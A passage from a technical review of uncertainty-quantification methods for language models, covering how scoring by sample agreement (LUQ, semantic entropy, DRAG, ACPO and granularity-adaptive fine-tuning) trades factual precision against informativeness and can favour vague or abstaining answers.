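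LUQ also scores each sentence as a whole, so one wrong date can worsen the score of a sentence that contains three correct facts. This favors sentences that contain few facts. A variant called LUQ-Atomic scores atomic claims instead, and its scores tracked factual precision more closely for all six models that Zhang and colleagues tested. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison of such methods, likewise found that scoring claims generally works better than scoring sentences. It also found that checking whether the other responses entail a claim did at least as well as more complex methods.

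### Correlations and refusals

Zhang and colleagues compared LUQ's uncertainty with FActScore's factual precision across the people in the FActScore dataset. The correlation was −0.60 for GPT-4, −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and between −0.71 and −0.78 for the other four models. So the models' biographies were usually more accurate when their samples agreed more. On a second dataset, about diseases, the correlations were −0.67 and −0.71 for the two models tested.

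Most of the models wrote a biography of everyone they were asked about, but GPT-4 answered only 86.6% of the prompts. FActScore skips refusals, so GPT-4's precision of 80.8% covers only the people it agreed to write about. Refusals could also distort the ensemble. If a model declined in every sample, the near-perfect agreement would lead the ensemble to return its refusal in preference to another model's biography. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave every refusal a factuality of 0 and an uncertainty of 1. This lowered GPT-4's precision to 72.4% and raised its uncertainty from 0.21 to 0.29. (Both changes imply that GPT-4 answered 89.6% of the prompts, so the 86.6% may be a misprint.)

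The penalty for refusals can turn a gain in precision into a loss. In a separate experiment, the other models declined the questions on which LUQ measured the most uncertainty. GPT-3.5's precision rose from 68.3% to 75.0% when it declined 15% of the questions, but that figure excludes the refusals. If each refusal had scored 0, precision would have fallen to about 64%.

However, the penalty covers only outright refusals. "Little is known about her, but she was a writer" counts as an ordinary answer and would probably score well on both agreement and precision.

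### The ensemble's gain and the missing claim counts

The table shows the four ensembles. The precision scores are percentages and include the penalty for refusals. The last column is an estimate that assumes the selected answers contain as many claims as their models' answers do on average.

| Models in the ensemble | Precision of best model alone | Precision of ensemble | Claims per answer, best model | Claims per answer, ensemble (estimate) |
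|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Vicuna 33B | 47.2 | 52.8 | 52.2 | 44.8 |
| Yi 34B, Tulu 2 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 55.7 | 58.8 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Vicuna 33B | 67.3 | 67.4 | 50.7 | 49.7 |
| GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Yi 34B | 72.1 | 76.6 | 52.2 | 51.3 |

The ensemble gained most when its members were about equally good. In the third row, GPT-3.5 supplied 92% of the answers, so there was little to gain. The gain also depends on the choice of uncertainty score. When Zhang and colleagues used an older score called eccentricity to select answers in the first ensemble, precision fell to 43.4%, below that of Tulu alone.

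Part of the gain in the last row comes from replacing GPT-4's refusals. GPT-4 alone scores 0 on those questions, whereas the ensemble can return a biography from GPT-3.5 or Yi. If GPT-4 declined about 10% of the prompts, replacements with an average precision of 43% would account for the whole gain. Selection makes the system more informative here, although without the penalty GPT-4 alone would score higher (80.8% against 76.6%).

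The first row is more worrying. Tulu's biographies contain 52 claims on average, but the ensemble took 58% of its answers from Gemini and Vicuna, whose biographies average 43 and 36. By this estimate, the ensemble's answers had 14% fewer claims than Tulu's, and the number of supported claims fell from about 25 to 24. So although precision rose by more than five points, the reader could have received slightly fewer true facts, along with far fewer false ones. The other rows show little change.

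These are only rough figures, since a model may write the most about the people for whom it has the lowest uncertainty. Claim counts also don't measure how specific the claims are. The data Zhang and colleagues published show that their models write answers of broadly similar size, but are not enough to determine whether the ensemble tends to choose the less detailed ones. Their prompt probably limited this problem by asking for the person's birth, education, career and awards, which leaves a model less room to be vague.

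### Bias shared by the two scores

The strong correlations don't rule out an effect of vagueness. Broad claims do well on both measures because other samples and Wikipedia tend to support them. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) studies the same kind of problem with length.

Researchers often evaluate an uncertainty score by its AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer gets a lower uncertainty than a random incorrect one. They need a program to decide which answers are correct, and the program makes mistakes. Santilli and colleagues proved that if the mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, they add noise without favouring any method. If the mistakes are related to the score, some methods look systematically better or worse than they are.

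Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model writes "The capital of France is Paris." ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, gives this answer an F1 of 0.29 because five of its six words are not in the reference. An evaluation with a common threshold of 0.5 marks it as wrong. The answer also has a lower probability than "Paris" alone would because it has more tokens. An uncertainty score based on that probability is then counted as detecting an error, although both measures only reflect the answer's length.

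Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven measures of correctness, on four models and four sets of questions with single answers. Counting an answer's tokens or characters appeared to be a competitive way to detect errors under many of the measures based on word overlap or text similarity. It came last under language-model judges, which agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers.

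Their proof applies to any shared bias, including one from vagueness. The biographies differ in one respect, because a broad claim that Wikipedia supports is true, and FActScore is right to count it. But some of the correlation could come from vague biographies that score well on both measures. Testing this would require comparing biographies of similar specificity, which Zhang and colleagues did not do.

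Whether shorter answers look more certain depends on the uncertainty score. In tests on translation, summarization and mathematics, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* that longer outputs looked less certain when scored by the probability of the whole sequence. They looked more certain under perplexity and mean token entropy, which average over tokens to remove the effect of length.

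Their remedy is to fit a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length and keep only the difference between the actual score and the prediction:

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha L + \beta)$$

$L$ is the length, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the fitted line. If quality depends on length, as it does in mathematics and summarization, a second line adds that effect back. This correction can remove a preference for short or long text, but not one for vague text, because a vague phrase can be longer than a specific one, as "in the 19th century" is longer than "in 1879".

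### Uncertain models and empty answers

Vague answers can also signal uncertainty. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) asked 14 models questions whose reference answers had at most three words, and told the models to be as concise as possible. They counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. On average, 29% of GPT-4o's responses were verbose, and 50% were on questions about books and film scripts.

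The longer responses included repeated questions, lists of possible answers, unnecessary detail and formatting, and what the paper calls ambiguity. One model's answer to a question about the size of a dataset with 3,029 items was "It is very large". Verbose responses contained on average 12 percentage points less of the reference answer than concise ones, even though longer text has more chances to include the right words. Uncertainty rose with response length in the four models for which the paper reports it.

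Zhang, Das and Zhang suggest a mechanism for this. When a model is uncertain, its probabilities for the first token are spread out, with no informative token standing out. The model may then begin with a safe, uninformative token, such as the start of a repeated question, and must keep writing to finish the sentence. But they don't report uncertainty separately for the ambiguous answers, so the result mostly concerns wordiness. Under their length rule, "very large" would also count as a concise answer.

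This finding and the idea that vagueness raises measured certainty can both hold because they involve different comparisons. Models may give vaguer answers when they have less information, so vagueness goes with uncertainty across questions. For a single question, the other samples are at least as likely to support a broader claim as a narrower one. Selection depends on this second relationship because it compares answers to the same question. A model will look unsure if it answers "very large" in only one of ten samples, but certain if it does so in all ten.

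### When long answers look alike

Comparing whole responses also makes a model seem more certain than it is. Zhang, Liu and colleagues note that earlier methods gave longer texts unexpectedly high similarity scores regardless of their content, which is why LUQ compares sentences. The number of clusters of equivalent responses correlated only weakly with factual precision, at −0.08 for GPT-4 and −0.12 for GPT-3.5.

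In one example, Yi 34B wrote three biographies of the actor Jonathan Haagensen. One called him Danish, two called him Brazilian, and each gave a different date of birth. But all three described an actor and model prominent in his country's entertainment industry. The older methods gave low uncertainty scores, presumably because the general outline was the same, while LUQ gave a high one. When the score covers the whole response, a model could therefore look more certain by adding stock material around the details that vary between its responses, which would make the answer longer and emptier.

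Detailed answers can agree with one another and still be false. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that gets a person's profession wrong and then invents a life to match. Its samples resemble one another because each builds on the same false premise, but the model answers inconsistently when asked about the profession on its own. The method therefore turns each claim into up to three questions, asks them without the biography in view, and assigns lower confidence to claims that the answers contradict and to the claims that follow them. It excludes refusals before scoring. This catches some specific inventions, but a broad claim such as "he was a public figure" would probably pass the questioning more easily than a precise one.

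### Compatible answers at different levels of detail

As in the BSkyB example, semantic entropy can penalize a model for being vague in some samples but not others. If five samples give Einstein's full date of birth and five give only the year, all ten can be true together, but they form two clusters because the full date entails the year and not the reverse. The entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. It would be 0 if all ten samples gave the full date, or if all ten gave only the year.

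A developer who selects for low semantic entropy favours a consistent level of detail across samples. Being consistently specific usually takes much more knowledge than being consistently vague, because the model's samples have to agree on a detail such as a date.

Kernel language entropy relaxes the rule by linking answers in a graph instead of sorting them into separate clusters. The link between two answers has a weight of 2 if each entails the other, 1 if only one entails the other, and 0 if neither does. The method calculates entropy from the whole graph. The five dates and five years would be partly connected, so their measured uncertainty would be lower than that of five dates and five contradictory dates.

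*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas et al., 2026) compared kernel language entropy with semantic entropy on twelve models that answer questions about images. Averaged over all the benchmarks, kernel language entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 and semantic entropy 0.71. The gain came from questions on which the ten samples were spread over many clusters. Free-form answers, whether short or long, formed between five and six clusters on average, compared with about two or fewer for multiple-choice questions. The paper did not measure how many of those clusters were compatible answers at different levels of detail, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to better handling of such answers. Kernel language entropy also does nothing to stop a model from being vague in every sample.

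### Selecting by agreement in open-ended tasks

LUQ-Ensemble chooses between models, but many methods choose between samples from one model. For questions with short answers, a developer can take a majority vote over the final answers. Open-ended answers rarely match word for word, so recent methods convert each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for the most typical answer.

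Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, group the vectors into clusters and return the answer closest to the centre of the largest cluster. With up to 256 samples per question, this beat choosing at random by up to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 in programming. For news summaries, the gain was about one point of ROUGE-1, which counts the words shared with a reference summary. In mathematics, answers far from the centre were much worse than random ones.

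In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) choose the answer whose vector is most similar to those of the other answers. Each vector comes from six extra tokens placed after the answer. They trained these tokens to give similar vectors to answers with the same conclusion and different vectors to the rest. The method might therefore treat an answer with less supporting detail as equivalent to a fuller one if both reach the same conclusion.

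Neither paper measures how much detail is lost by selecting the response with the lowest uncertainty. This matters little in mathematics and programming, where a vague solution fails the test. For summaries, word overlap with a reference rose slightly in both papers, so selection probably did not remove much content. But word overlap would barely change if a summary replaced an exact date with its year, because only a word or two would differ.

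TruthfulQA would have allowed a more direct check, but Oh and Lee report only its truthfulness score, not its informativeness score. Truthfulness rose from 39.9% to 43.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and by about one point for two other models. Since an answer that makes no claim also counts as truthful, the increase could come from better answers, less informative ones, or both.

Bouchard and colleagues remove individual claims whose confidence falls below a threshold, instead of choosing a whole answer. They found this very effective at improving factuality. The loss of information is easier to see with this method, because a developer can count the claims removed. They treat setting the threshold as a trade-off between precision and recall.

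Counting claims would still not detect a selection method that picks "the 19th century" over "1879". *Granuscore* (2026) introduces a score for how coarse or fine a sentence's description is, which can be computed without a reference answer. In tests of six language models on four question-answering benchmarks, the score showed consistent differences in level of detail between questions, reference answers and the models' answers. Comparing the score of each selected answer with those of the rejected samples would directly test whether selection by agreement favours coarser wording.

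## Questions that can be answered at several levels of detail

Coarsening is easiest to see in questions that ask for a single fact. A researcher can list the correct answers from the most specific to the broadest and check which one a model gives. Most tests instead compare the answer with a single reference, usually the most specific one. If the reference is "4 August 1961", a model that says Barack Obama was born in 1961 may get the same mark as one that says 1947.

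Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, argued that tests like this underestimate what models know. They asked ChatGPT when the professor Mark Bils was born, and its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three dates are wrong, but the year is right.

### Scoring against a list of correct answers

GRANOLA QA, short for "granularity of labels", instead gives each question a list of correct answers, from fine to coarse. It has 12,452 questions of 16 kinds, such as who wrote a book or where someone died. Google's PaLM 2-L model wrote the lists using short descriptions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with instructions to stop before the answers became trivial. For the author of *The Adding Machine*, the list is "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright". The lists average 2.9 answers. In a manual check of 124 questions,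 every answer was true, but about 6% of cases included a trivial answer (such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer) and 9% had a problem with the order of the answers.

An answer is accurate if it matches anything on the list. Its informativeness depends on the position $i$ of the finest entry that it matches:

$$\text{informativeness} = e^{-\lambda (i-1)}$$

The most specific correct answer scores 1 for informativeness, and an answer that matches none of the reference answers scores 0. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the penalty for vagueness. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, "an American playwright" scores 0.61 and "a playwright" 0.37. "I don't know" also scores 0 for informativeness, but it neither raises nor lowers accuracy.

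The formula counts steps on the list but doesn't measure how much less specific each step makes the answer. With this $\lambda$, going from "Elmer Rice" to "an American playwright" lowers the score by 0.39, and so would going from a town to its county.

### Merging samples into the answer they share

Yona and colleagues also proposed Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), a way to find the right level of detail without retraining the model. The model answers the question several times. A model is then prompted to give the most specific answer consistent with all of the samples, or "IDK" if they have nothing meaningful in common. Samples of Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin become "Germany", whereas a majority vote would return Hamburg. Drawing more samples, or sampling more randomly, tends to make the merged answer broader because the samples disagree more.

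The paper reports that DRAG's accuracy is nearly 20 points higher when the same answers are marked against the whole list rather than against the most specific answer alone. For ordinary decoding, the difference is only about 5 points, because the model nearly always answers at the most specific level, whether or not it is right.

The improvement over ordinary decoding is smaller. PaLM 2-M, the medium-sized model, got 50% of the questions wrong when it always chose the most probable next token. With DRAG it got about 36% wrong and declined 7%, so its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 50% to about 61%. Prompts that invited the model to say "IDK" reduced errors by a similar amount, but the model then declined up to 20% of the questions.

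Informativeness also rose for both sizes of PaLM 2, although this result depends on how much credit a coarser answer gets. The share of questions that PaLM 2-M answered correctly at the finest level fell from about 45% to 37%, while the share with a correct but coarser answer rose from 5% to 20%. If all the coarser answers were one step down the list, the average would rise only if each counted for more than about half as much as a specific one. DRAG therefore made the model vaguer on some questions that it would have answered correctly in full, but it also produced partial answers to questions that the model would have got wrong.

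Yona and colleagues find that as the subjects of the questions become less popular on Wikipedia, accuracy at the finest level falls steeply, but DRAG's accuracy against the whole list levels off. This could mean that models have coarse knowledge of obscure people and places or, as they acknowledge, that coarse answers are easier to guess. For example, if a person with a Russian-sounding name never appeared in a model's training data, the model can still answer "Russia" and will often be right.

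### Training a model to choose the level

DRAG needs many samples for every question it answers. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, used sampling only to prepare training data, so the trained model could choose a level of detail in a single answer. They tested LFM2.5 (1.2 billion parameters), Ministral 3 (3 billion), Qwen3.5 (9 billion) and Gemma 4 (31 billion). The questions were about when and where 1,640 prominent people were born and died.

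For each question, the researchers drew 20 samples from the model and looked for the most specific value that at least 16 of them shared, such as a year common to different dates or a country containing different cities. Choosing the most specific value that meets this 80% threshold keeps the rule from defaulting to the broadest answer. In the example of Einstein's birthday, where eight of ten samples gave March 1879, the rule would select the month, even though the year and the century have higher agreement.

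Ellinger and Groh then rewrote the sampled answers to state the shared value, kept the model's own wording where they could, and fine-tuned the model on the result. If at least 16 samples contained a usable date or place but no value reached the threshold, the training answer was "I don't know". They left out questions with fewer than 16 usable samples. The procedure does not check whether the shared value is true.

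The training answers therefore differ a lot between models:

| Level of training answer | LFM | Ministral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 89 | 543 | 1,012 | 1,318 |
| Year | 626 | 728 | 583 | 561 |
| Century | 728 | 144 | 37 | 53 |
| City | 60 | 60 | 196 | 1,287 |
| Country | 434 | 269 | 452 | 352 |
| "I don't know" | 748 | 608 | 308 | 105 |
| All levels, including those not shown | 3,418 | 3,015 | 3,187 | 4,339 |

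A small second set of 69 to 85 questions per model came from GRANOLA. The model had to recognize answers instead of producing them. A level of detail passed if the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than each of 20 wrong ones, under three wordings of the question. This set carried 5% of the weight in training.

### A score with a penalty for errors

To judge the results, Ellinger and Groh replaced GRANOLA's steps with a measure of how many possibilities an answer rules out. The value of a correct answer at level $\ell$ is

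$$G(\ell) = \frac{\log\left(\Omega_{\text{prior}} / \Omega(\ell)\right)}{\log\left(\Omega_{\text{prior}} / \Omega^{*}\right)}$$

Here $\Omega_{\text{prior}}$ is the range of possibilities before the model answers, $\Omega(\ell)$ is the range an answer at level $\ell$ leaves open, and $\Omega^{*}$ is the range at the finest level. For dates, $\Omega_{\text{prior}}$ is a window of 1,000 years, so a correct century is worth 0.18, a decade 0.36, a year 0.54, a month 0.73 and a day 1. For places, $\Omega_{\text{prior}}$ is the 1,092 cities in the dataset, and a correct continent is worth 0.18, a country 0.51, a region 0.80 and a city 1.

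The utility of an answer is

$$U = \begin{cases} G(\ell) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if the model gives no answer} \\ -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

As in GAMUT, the penalty determines how confident a model must be before it should give more detail. A model that is certain of the year should name the day only if it is more than 77% sure of the day.

The penalty also makes very broad answers risky. An answer worth $G$ beats "I don't know" only if its probability of being right exceeds $1/(1+G)$, which is 0.5 for a day but 0.85 for a century. So if 16 of 20 samples agree on a century, giving that answer would lose utility on average, even if the share of samples that agree equalled the probability of being right.

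### High accuracy with little information

The main comparison is with fixed coarsening, which takes the untuned model's answers and reduces any detail finer than a chosen level to that level. Ellinger and Groh chose the level with the highest utility on the test questions themselves, which gives this baseline an advantage no real system would have. For dates, the best level was the century for LFM and the year for the other models. The table gives accuracy in per cent and utility multiplied by 100.

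| Dates | Untuned: accuracy | Untuned: utility | Fixed level: accuracy | Fixed level: utility | Fine-tuned: accuracy | Fine-tuned: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | 13.84 | −73.52 | 87.11 | 3.40 | 55.97 | 3.49 |
| Ministral | 38.36 | −23.83 | 74.53 | 15.04 | 69.50 | 29.59 |
| Qwen | 61.01 | 19.98 | 83.96 | 29.25 | 70.13 | 37.50 |
| Gemma | 50.00 | −2.63 | 83.33 | 29.85 | 62.58 | 15.52 |

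Accuracy alone would favor a version of LFM that answers every question with a century over a fine-tuned version with practically the same utility. The century-only version is right 87.11% of the time, but each correct answer is worth only 0.18. Its correct answers add about 16 points of utility, and its errors subtract about 12. The fine-tuned version is right only 55.97% of the time, but it has similar utility because its correct answers are worth more and it declines many questions.

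Another test on LFM gave a similar result. When Ellinger and Groh removed the "I don't know" examples from training, accuracy on dates rose from 64% to 79% on a separate set of questions, but utility fell from 8.3 to 1.4.

The paper also gives utility without the penalty for errors. The difference between the two versions is the error rate, so it is possible to work out what the models did before and after fine-tuning (figures in per cent):

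| Questions and model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, LFM | 14 → 56 | 86 → 14 | 1 → 30 |
| Dates, Ministral | 38 → 70 | 61 → 10 | 0 → 20 |
| Dates, Qwen | 61 → 70 | 39 → 20 | 0 → 10 |
| Dates, Gemma | 50 → 63 | 48 → 36 | 2 → 2 |
| Places, LFM | 31 → 48 | 65 → 8 | 4 → 44 |
| Places, Ministral | 44 → 32 | 56 → 6 | 0 → 62 |
| Places, Qwen | 40 → 65 | 59 → 18 | 0 → 17 |
| Places, Gemma | 59 → 61 | 40 → 39 | 1 → 0 |

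For dates, fine-tuning usually increased correct information and reduced errors, because the models often gave a correct year where they had previously given a wrong day. Without the penalty, the score for dates rose for every model except Qwen, whose score fell by two points.

For places, all four models gave the reader less correct information after tuning. In the extreme case, Ministral's score without the penalty fell from 43.93 to 11.13, and it declined 62% of the questions. Its utility still rose, from −11.97 to 4.83, because it made so few errors. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how bad an error is. If the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about two-thirds of the credit for a correct city, the untuned Ministral would be more useful. For LFM and Qwen, the threshold is only about a quarter of that credit.

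Fine-tuning clearly outperformed the best fixed level in three of the eight combinations of model and question type (Ministral on dates, and LFM and Qwen on places) and was clearly worse in one (Gemma on dates). In the other four, the 95% confidence intervals are consistent with no difference.

With the same 20 samples, DRAG had much higher utility than fine-tuning for Ministral on places (16.58 against 4.83) and about the same for Qwen on dates. But it did badly with LFM, which sometimes repeated parts of the prompt instead of merging the samples.

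A control experiment indicates that the gain in accuracy came from the agreement between samples, not from the extra training. Ellinger and Groh trained another copy of LFM on its own single answers, rewritten in the same way but kept at their original level of detail. This copy's accuracy on dates was 12.9%, slightly below that of the untuned model. A copy trained on shared values from the same questions reached 58.2%.

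### Why Gemma did worse

Fine-tuning left Gemma, the largest of the four models, with a utility of 15.52 on dates, far below the 29.85 from cutting all its dates to the year. For places, the best fixed level was the city, which leaves the untuned answers unchanged. Fine-tuning scored slightly lower, but the difference is within the noise.

The likely reason is that Gemma's samples agree with one another even when they are wrong. More than half of its training answers for dates were exact days, although only half of the untuned model's answers about dates were correct. For example, all 20 samples implied that the chemist Harold Urey was born in 1898. He was born in 1893, but the fine-tuned model gives 1898. Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model repeats every time.

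A stricter threshold might have helped. On the development questions, requiring all 20 samples to agree would have raised the utility of Gemma's training answers on dates from 26.37 to 35.66 and lowered the share of questions with a training answer from 91% to 86%. For LFM, the same change would have lowered that share from 87% to 39%. Ellinger and Groh wanted one threshold for every model and didn't retrain with a stricter one.

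Gemma did improve with a simple prompt that asked for the finest level it was confident about. Its utility on places rose from 19.21 to 33.03, the best score for any model in that category.

### Losing to "an author"

The models also answered kinds of questions that were not in their training, including 2,654 GRANOLA questions about authors, spouses, owners and record labels. Some of their answers became less specific in a sensible way. The untuned LFM attributed the *Henriade* to Jean Racine, while the fine-tuned one said that a French author wrote it, which is correct because the author was Voltaire. Accuracy rose for all four models, for example from 20% to 53% for Qwen.

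On these questions and two other sets, the models also gave coarser answers more often where the untuned model had been less confident. As measured by an automatic judge, the odds of a coarser answer were 1.3 to 11.3 times as high in the least confident quarter of answers as in the most confident quarter.

Ellinger and Groh compared each new answer with the old one to see whether the new answers were better overall. A correct answer beat an abstention, an abstention beat an error, and the more specific of two correct answers won. The fine-tuned versions of the three smaller models won more comparisons than they lost. Gemma lost 47% and won 14%, mostly because it now gave wrong answers to questions it had previously declined.

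A weakness of this rule is that an answer with almost no information can win by being true. Ellinger and Groh therefore added a baseline that always gives a generic answer, such as that the book "was written by an author" or the person "was married to someone". These answers are correct by construction, and they won more comparisons than they lost against every model, before and after fine-tuning.

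| Model | Model wins, untuned | Model wins, fine-tuned | Generic answer wins, fine-tuned | Ties, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | 6.8% | 33.0% | 61.9% | 5.1% |
| Ministral | 11.5% | 34.4% | 63.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen | 20.3% | 32.8% | 48.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma | 25.2% | 31.8% | 63.9% | 4.1% |

The generic answer "an author" wins mainly because the models are often wrong or decline to answer. These wins don't make it a better answer than the models give, since a reader learns nothing from it. The comparison shows how many of the models' answers were both correct and more informative than the question itself, and that number rose for every model.

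The ties, correct answers that were no more specific than the generic ones, are more worrying. Qwen had none before fine-tuning, but afterwards they made up more than a third of its correct answers, so much of its large gain in accuracy came from answers with almost no content.

### Training towards the most specific answer

*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) instead assumes that a model could often give a more specific correct answer than it does. For example, a model may answer that Obama was born in the United States, because the two names often appear together in its training text, when it could have named the hospital.

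The training set has 3,000 questions with answers ordered by how informative they are. A third of the questions come from GRANOLA. The rest ask for lists, such as the cities where a company publishes newspapers, and their most informative answer is the complete list. In the first of two training stages, the model answers each question. If its answer is correct, it trains on an answer one level more informative, or skips the question if it has already given the most informative one. If its answer is wrong, it trains on "I don't know".

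In the second stage, the reward is $1/\sqrt{j}$ for a correct answer at level $j$, where level 1 is the most informative, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Cohen and colleagues trained only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, directly on this reward. They got similar results with a method that takes less compute, which uses the reward to rank pairs of answers and trains the model to prefer the better one, so they used only that method for the other models.

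The reward alone penalizes vague answers fairly lightly. A correct answer at the second level gets a reward of 0.71, so a model that is certain of that answer should give the first-level answer only if it is more than 85% sure of it. Under Ellinger and Groh's utility, a model that is certain of the country needs to be only 75% sure of the city. Most of the direct push towards detail therefore comes from the first stage of training, which supplies the finer answer from the reference list. The model may learn new facts this way, whereas Ellinger and Groh tried to limit training to what the model already produces or recognizes.

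Accuracy and informativeness on GRANOLA both rose for all five models:

| Model | Accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.1 → 56.7 | 37.5 → 51.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.3 → 62.6 | 42.9 → 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.1 → 74.8 | 53.4 → 64.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.9 → 72.5 | 53.9 → 64.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.5 → 68.8 | 51.7 → 60.7 |

Informativeness rose by more than accuracy in the two smallest models and by less in the other three. In those three, the gain in informativeness could come mostly from getting more questions right rather than from giving more specific answers to the same questions. The list questions are better evidence of added detail. On one set, Llama 3.1 8B found 17.4% of the correct items, up from 8.9%, and the share of the items it listed that were correct stayed at about 22%.

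Cohen and colleagues conclude that accuracy and informativeness can improve together. On other question sets, though, the trained models declined to answer more often. After training, Llama 3.1 8B was right on 70.1% of the trivia questions it answered, up from 53.5%, but the share of all trivia questions it answered correctly fell from 53.5% to 47.2%. On a set of real search queries, that share fell from 28.9% to 21.5%. The training therefore led to fewer correct answers, because the models abstained more often rather than answering more vaguely.

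The tuning may also have encouraged padding. In a sample of 200 mistakes, 13% involved answers much longer than the untuned model's. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model learned to treat length as a sign of informativeness.

### Measuring detail without a list of answers

All of these scores need an ordered list of correct answers, or at least a hierarchy such as days, months and years. Granuscore needs neither and gives any text a number from 0 to 100, with higher numbers for coarser descriptions. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, "Tony Hawk was born in the United States" scores 55, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82.

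The method uses a model that places words and phrases in a space with general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out. A program splits the text into noun phrases and similar units, then measures each unit's distance from the centre and its similarity to 999 fixed reference entities. A second model, trained on GRANOLA's levels, turns these measurements into a score for each unit. The text's score is essentially the average of its unit scores.

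Granuscore measures how finely a text describes the things it mentions, not how much information it gives about them. Adding "and set a new record" to "The skateboarder won the competition" gives the reader more information but doesn't describe the skateboarder more finely. A long answer could therefore lose half its claims and keep the same score.

*Granuscore* reports that its score correctly ranked two GRANOLA answers by specificity 89% of the time when they answered the same question and 84% of the time when they answered different questions. Ranking by word count did no better than chance. This test is fairly easy because the training data came from the same source, although no answer appeared in both the training and test sets.

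Ellinger and Groh then compared the score with human judgments, and it did much worse. Two annotators judged 200 pairs of answers from untuned and fine-tuned models, marking one answer as finer, the two as equal, or the pair as not comparable. They agreed on 68% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.55. The annotators resolved their disagreements by discussion. The table shows how often automatic measures matched the final labels on the 162 pairs that could be ordered.

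| Measure | Agreement with human labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Granuscore | 58% | 0.26 |
| Word count | 64% | 0.38 |
| Granuscore and word count together | 70% | 0.48 |
| GPT-6 Luna as a judge | 75% | 0.57 |

Word count probably does better here because the fine-tuned models often coarsen an answer by dropping words, as in "April 1991" for "April 20, 1991". In GRANOLA, the coarser answer can be longer, as in "an American playwright" for "Elmer Rice". The best combination gives word count more than twice the weight of Granuscore. This combination may be good enough for comparing two finished models, but using it to train a model would reward longer answers.

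## Training a model to prefer claims its own samples repeat

Ellinger and Groh used agreement between samples to choose how much detail to give about a single fact. A long answer contains many facts, so a developer can count how many of them the model's other samples repeat and train the model to write answers with a high count. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does this, called ACPO. ACPO is a good test of whether rewarding agreement makes answers less informative, because its training signal comes entirely from the model's own samples and the paper gives claim counts before and after training.

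### How ACPO scores an answer

The training data are 2,097 questions from LongFact, which ask for as many specific details as possible, such as names, numbers and dates. The model writes 30 answers to each question. A program splits the answers into sentences, converts each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning, and groups similar sentences from all 30 answers into clusters. A sentence scores +1 if its cluster contains another sentence and −1 otherwise. An answer's score is the sum of its sentences' scores.

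For each question, the highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. The model then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Scoring the answers to one question takes 3.3 seconds, compared with 1,376 seconds if GPT-4 extracts and checks the claims.

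Chen and colleagues call the sentences atomic facts, but most contain several atomic claims. Llama 3 8B's answers to LongFact's test questions contain about 121 claims each, and each of its training answers contributes to about 23 clusters, which suggests roughly five claims per sentence. As with LUQ, one unusual detail can therefore lower the score of a sentence whose other claims are common.

### Adding up scores or averaging them

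Let $p_i$ be the probability that sentence $i$ shares its cluster with another sentence. Its expected contribution is $p_i - (1 - p_i)$, so the expected score of an answer with $n$ sentences is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2p_i - 1)$$

An extra sentence raises this sum only if it is more likely than not to share a cluster. A mean would instead reward a model for dropping all but its most common sentences.

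If the four claims in the short biography of Einstein are separate sentences with the same probabilities as before (1.0 for physicist, 0.9 for the Nobel Prize, 0.8 for Ulm and 0.5 for the exact date of birth), they contribute 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0 points to the sum. Keeping the first three therefore raises the sum, while keeping or dropping the date makes no difference. But replacing the date with "1879", which has a probability of 1.0, would add a full point. Adding up the scores therefore still rewards making uncertain claims less specific, even though it removes the incentive to delete likely ones.

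ACPO's rule is more lenient than this example, because a sentence needs only one match among the 29 other answers. If each of them independently contains a match with probability $a$, then

$$p = 1 - (1 - a)^{29}$$

A sentence's chance of scoring +1 is above one half whenever the share $a$ of other answers that repeat it is above about 2.4%, and it reaches 95% when one in ten repeat it. If the model's samples are split between 14 March, 15 March and 14 April in the proportions 5:3:2, all three dates will almost certainly score +1, although two of them are wrong. Sentences that differ only in the date may also have vectors similar enough to fall into one cluster. The score mainly penalizes details that the model invents only once, and it gives the model little reason to replace a date with its year.

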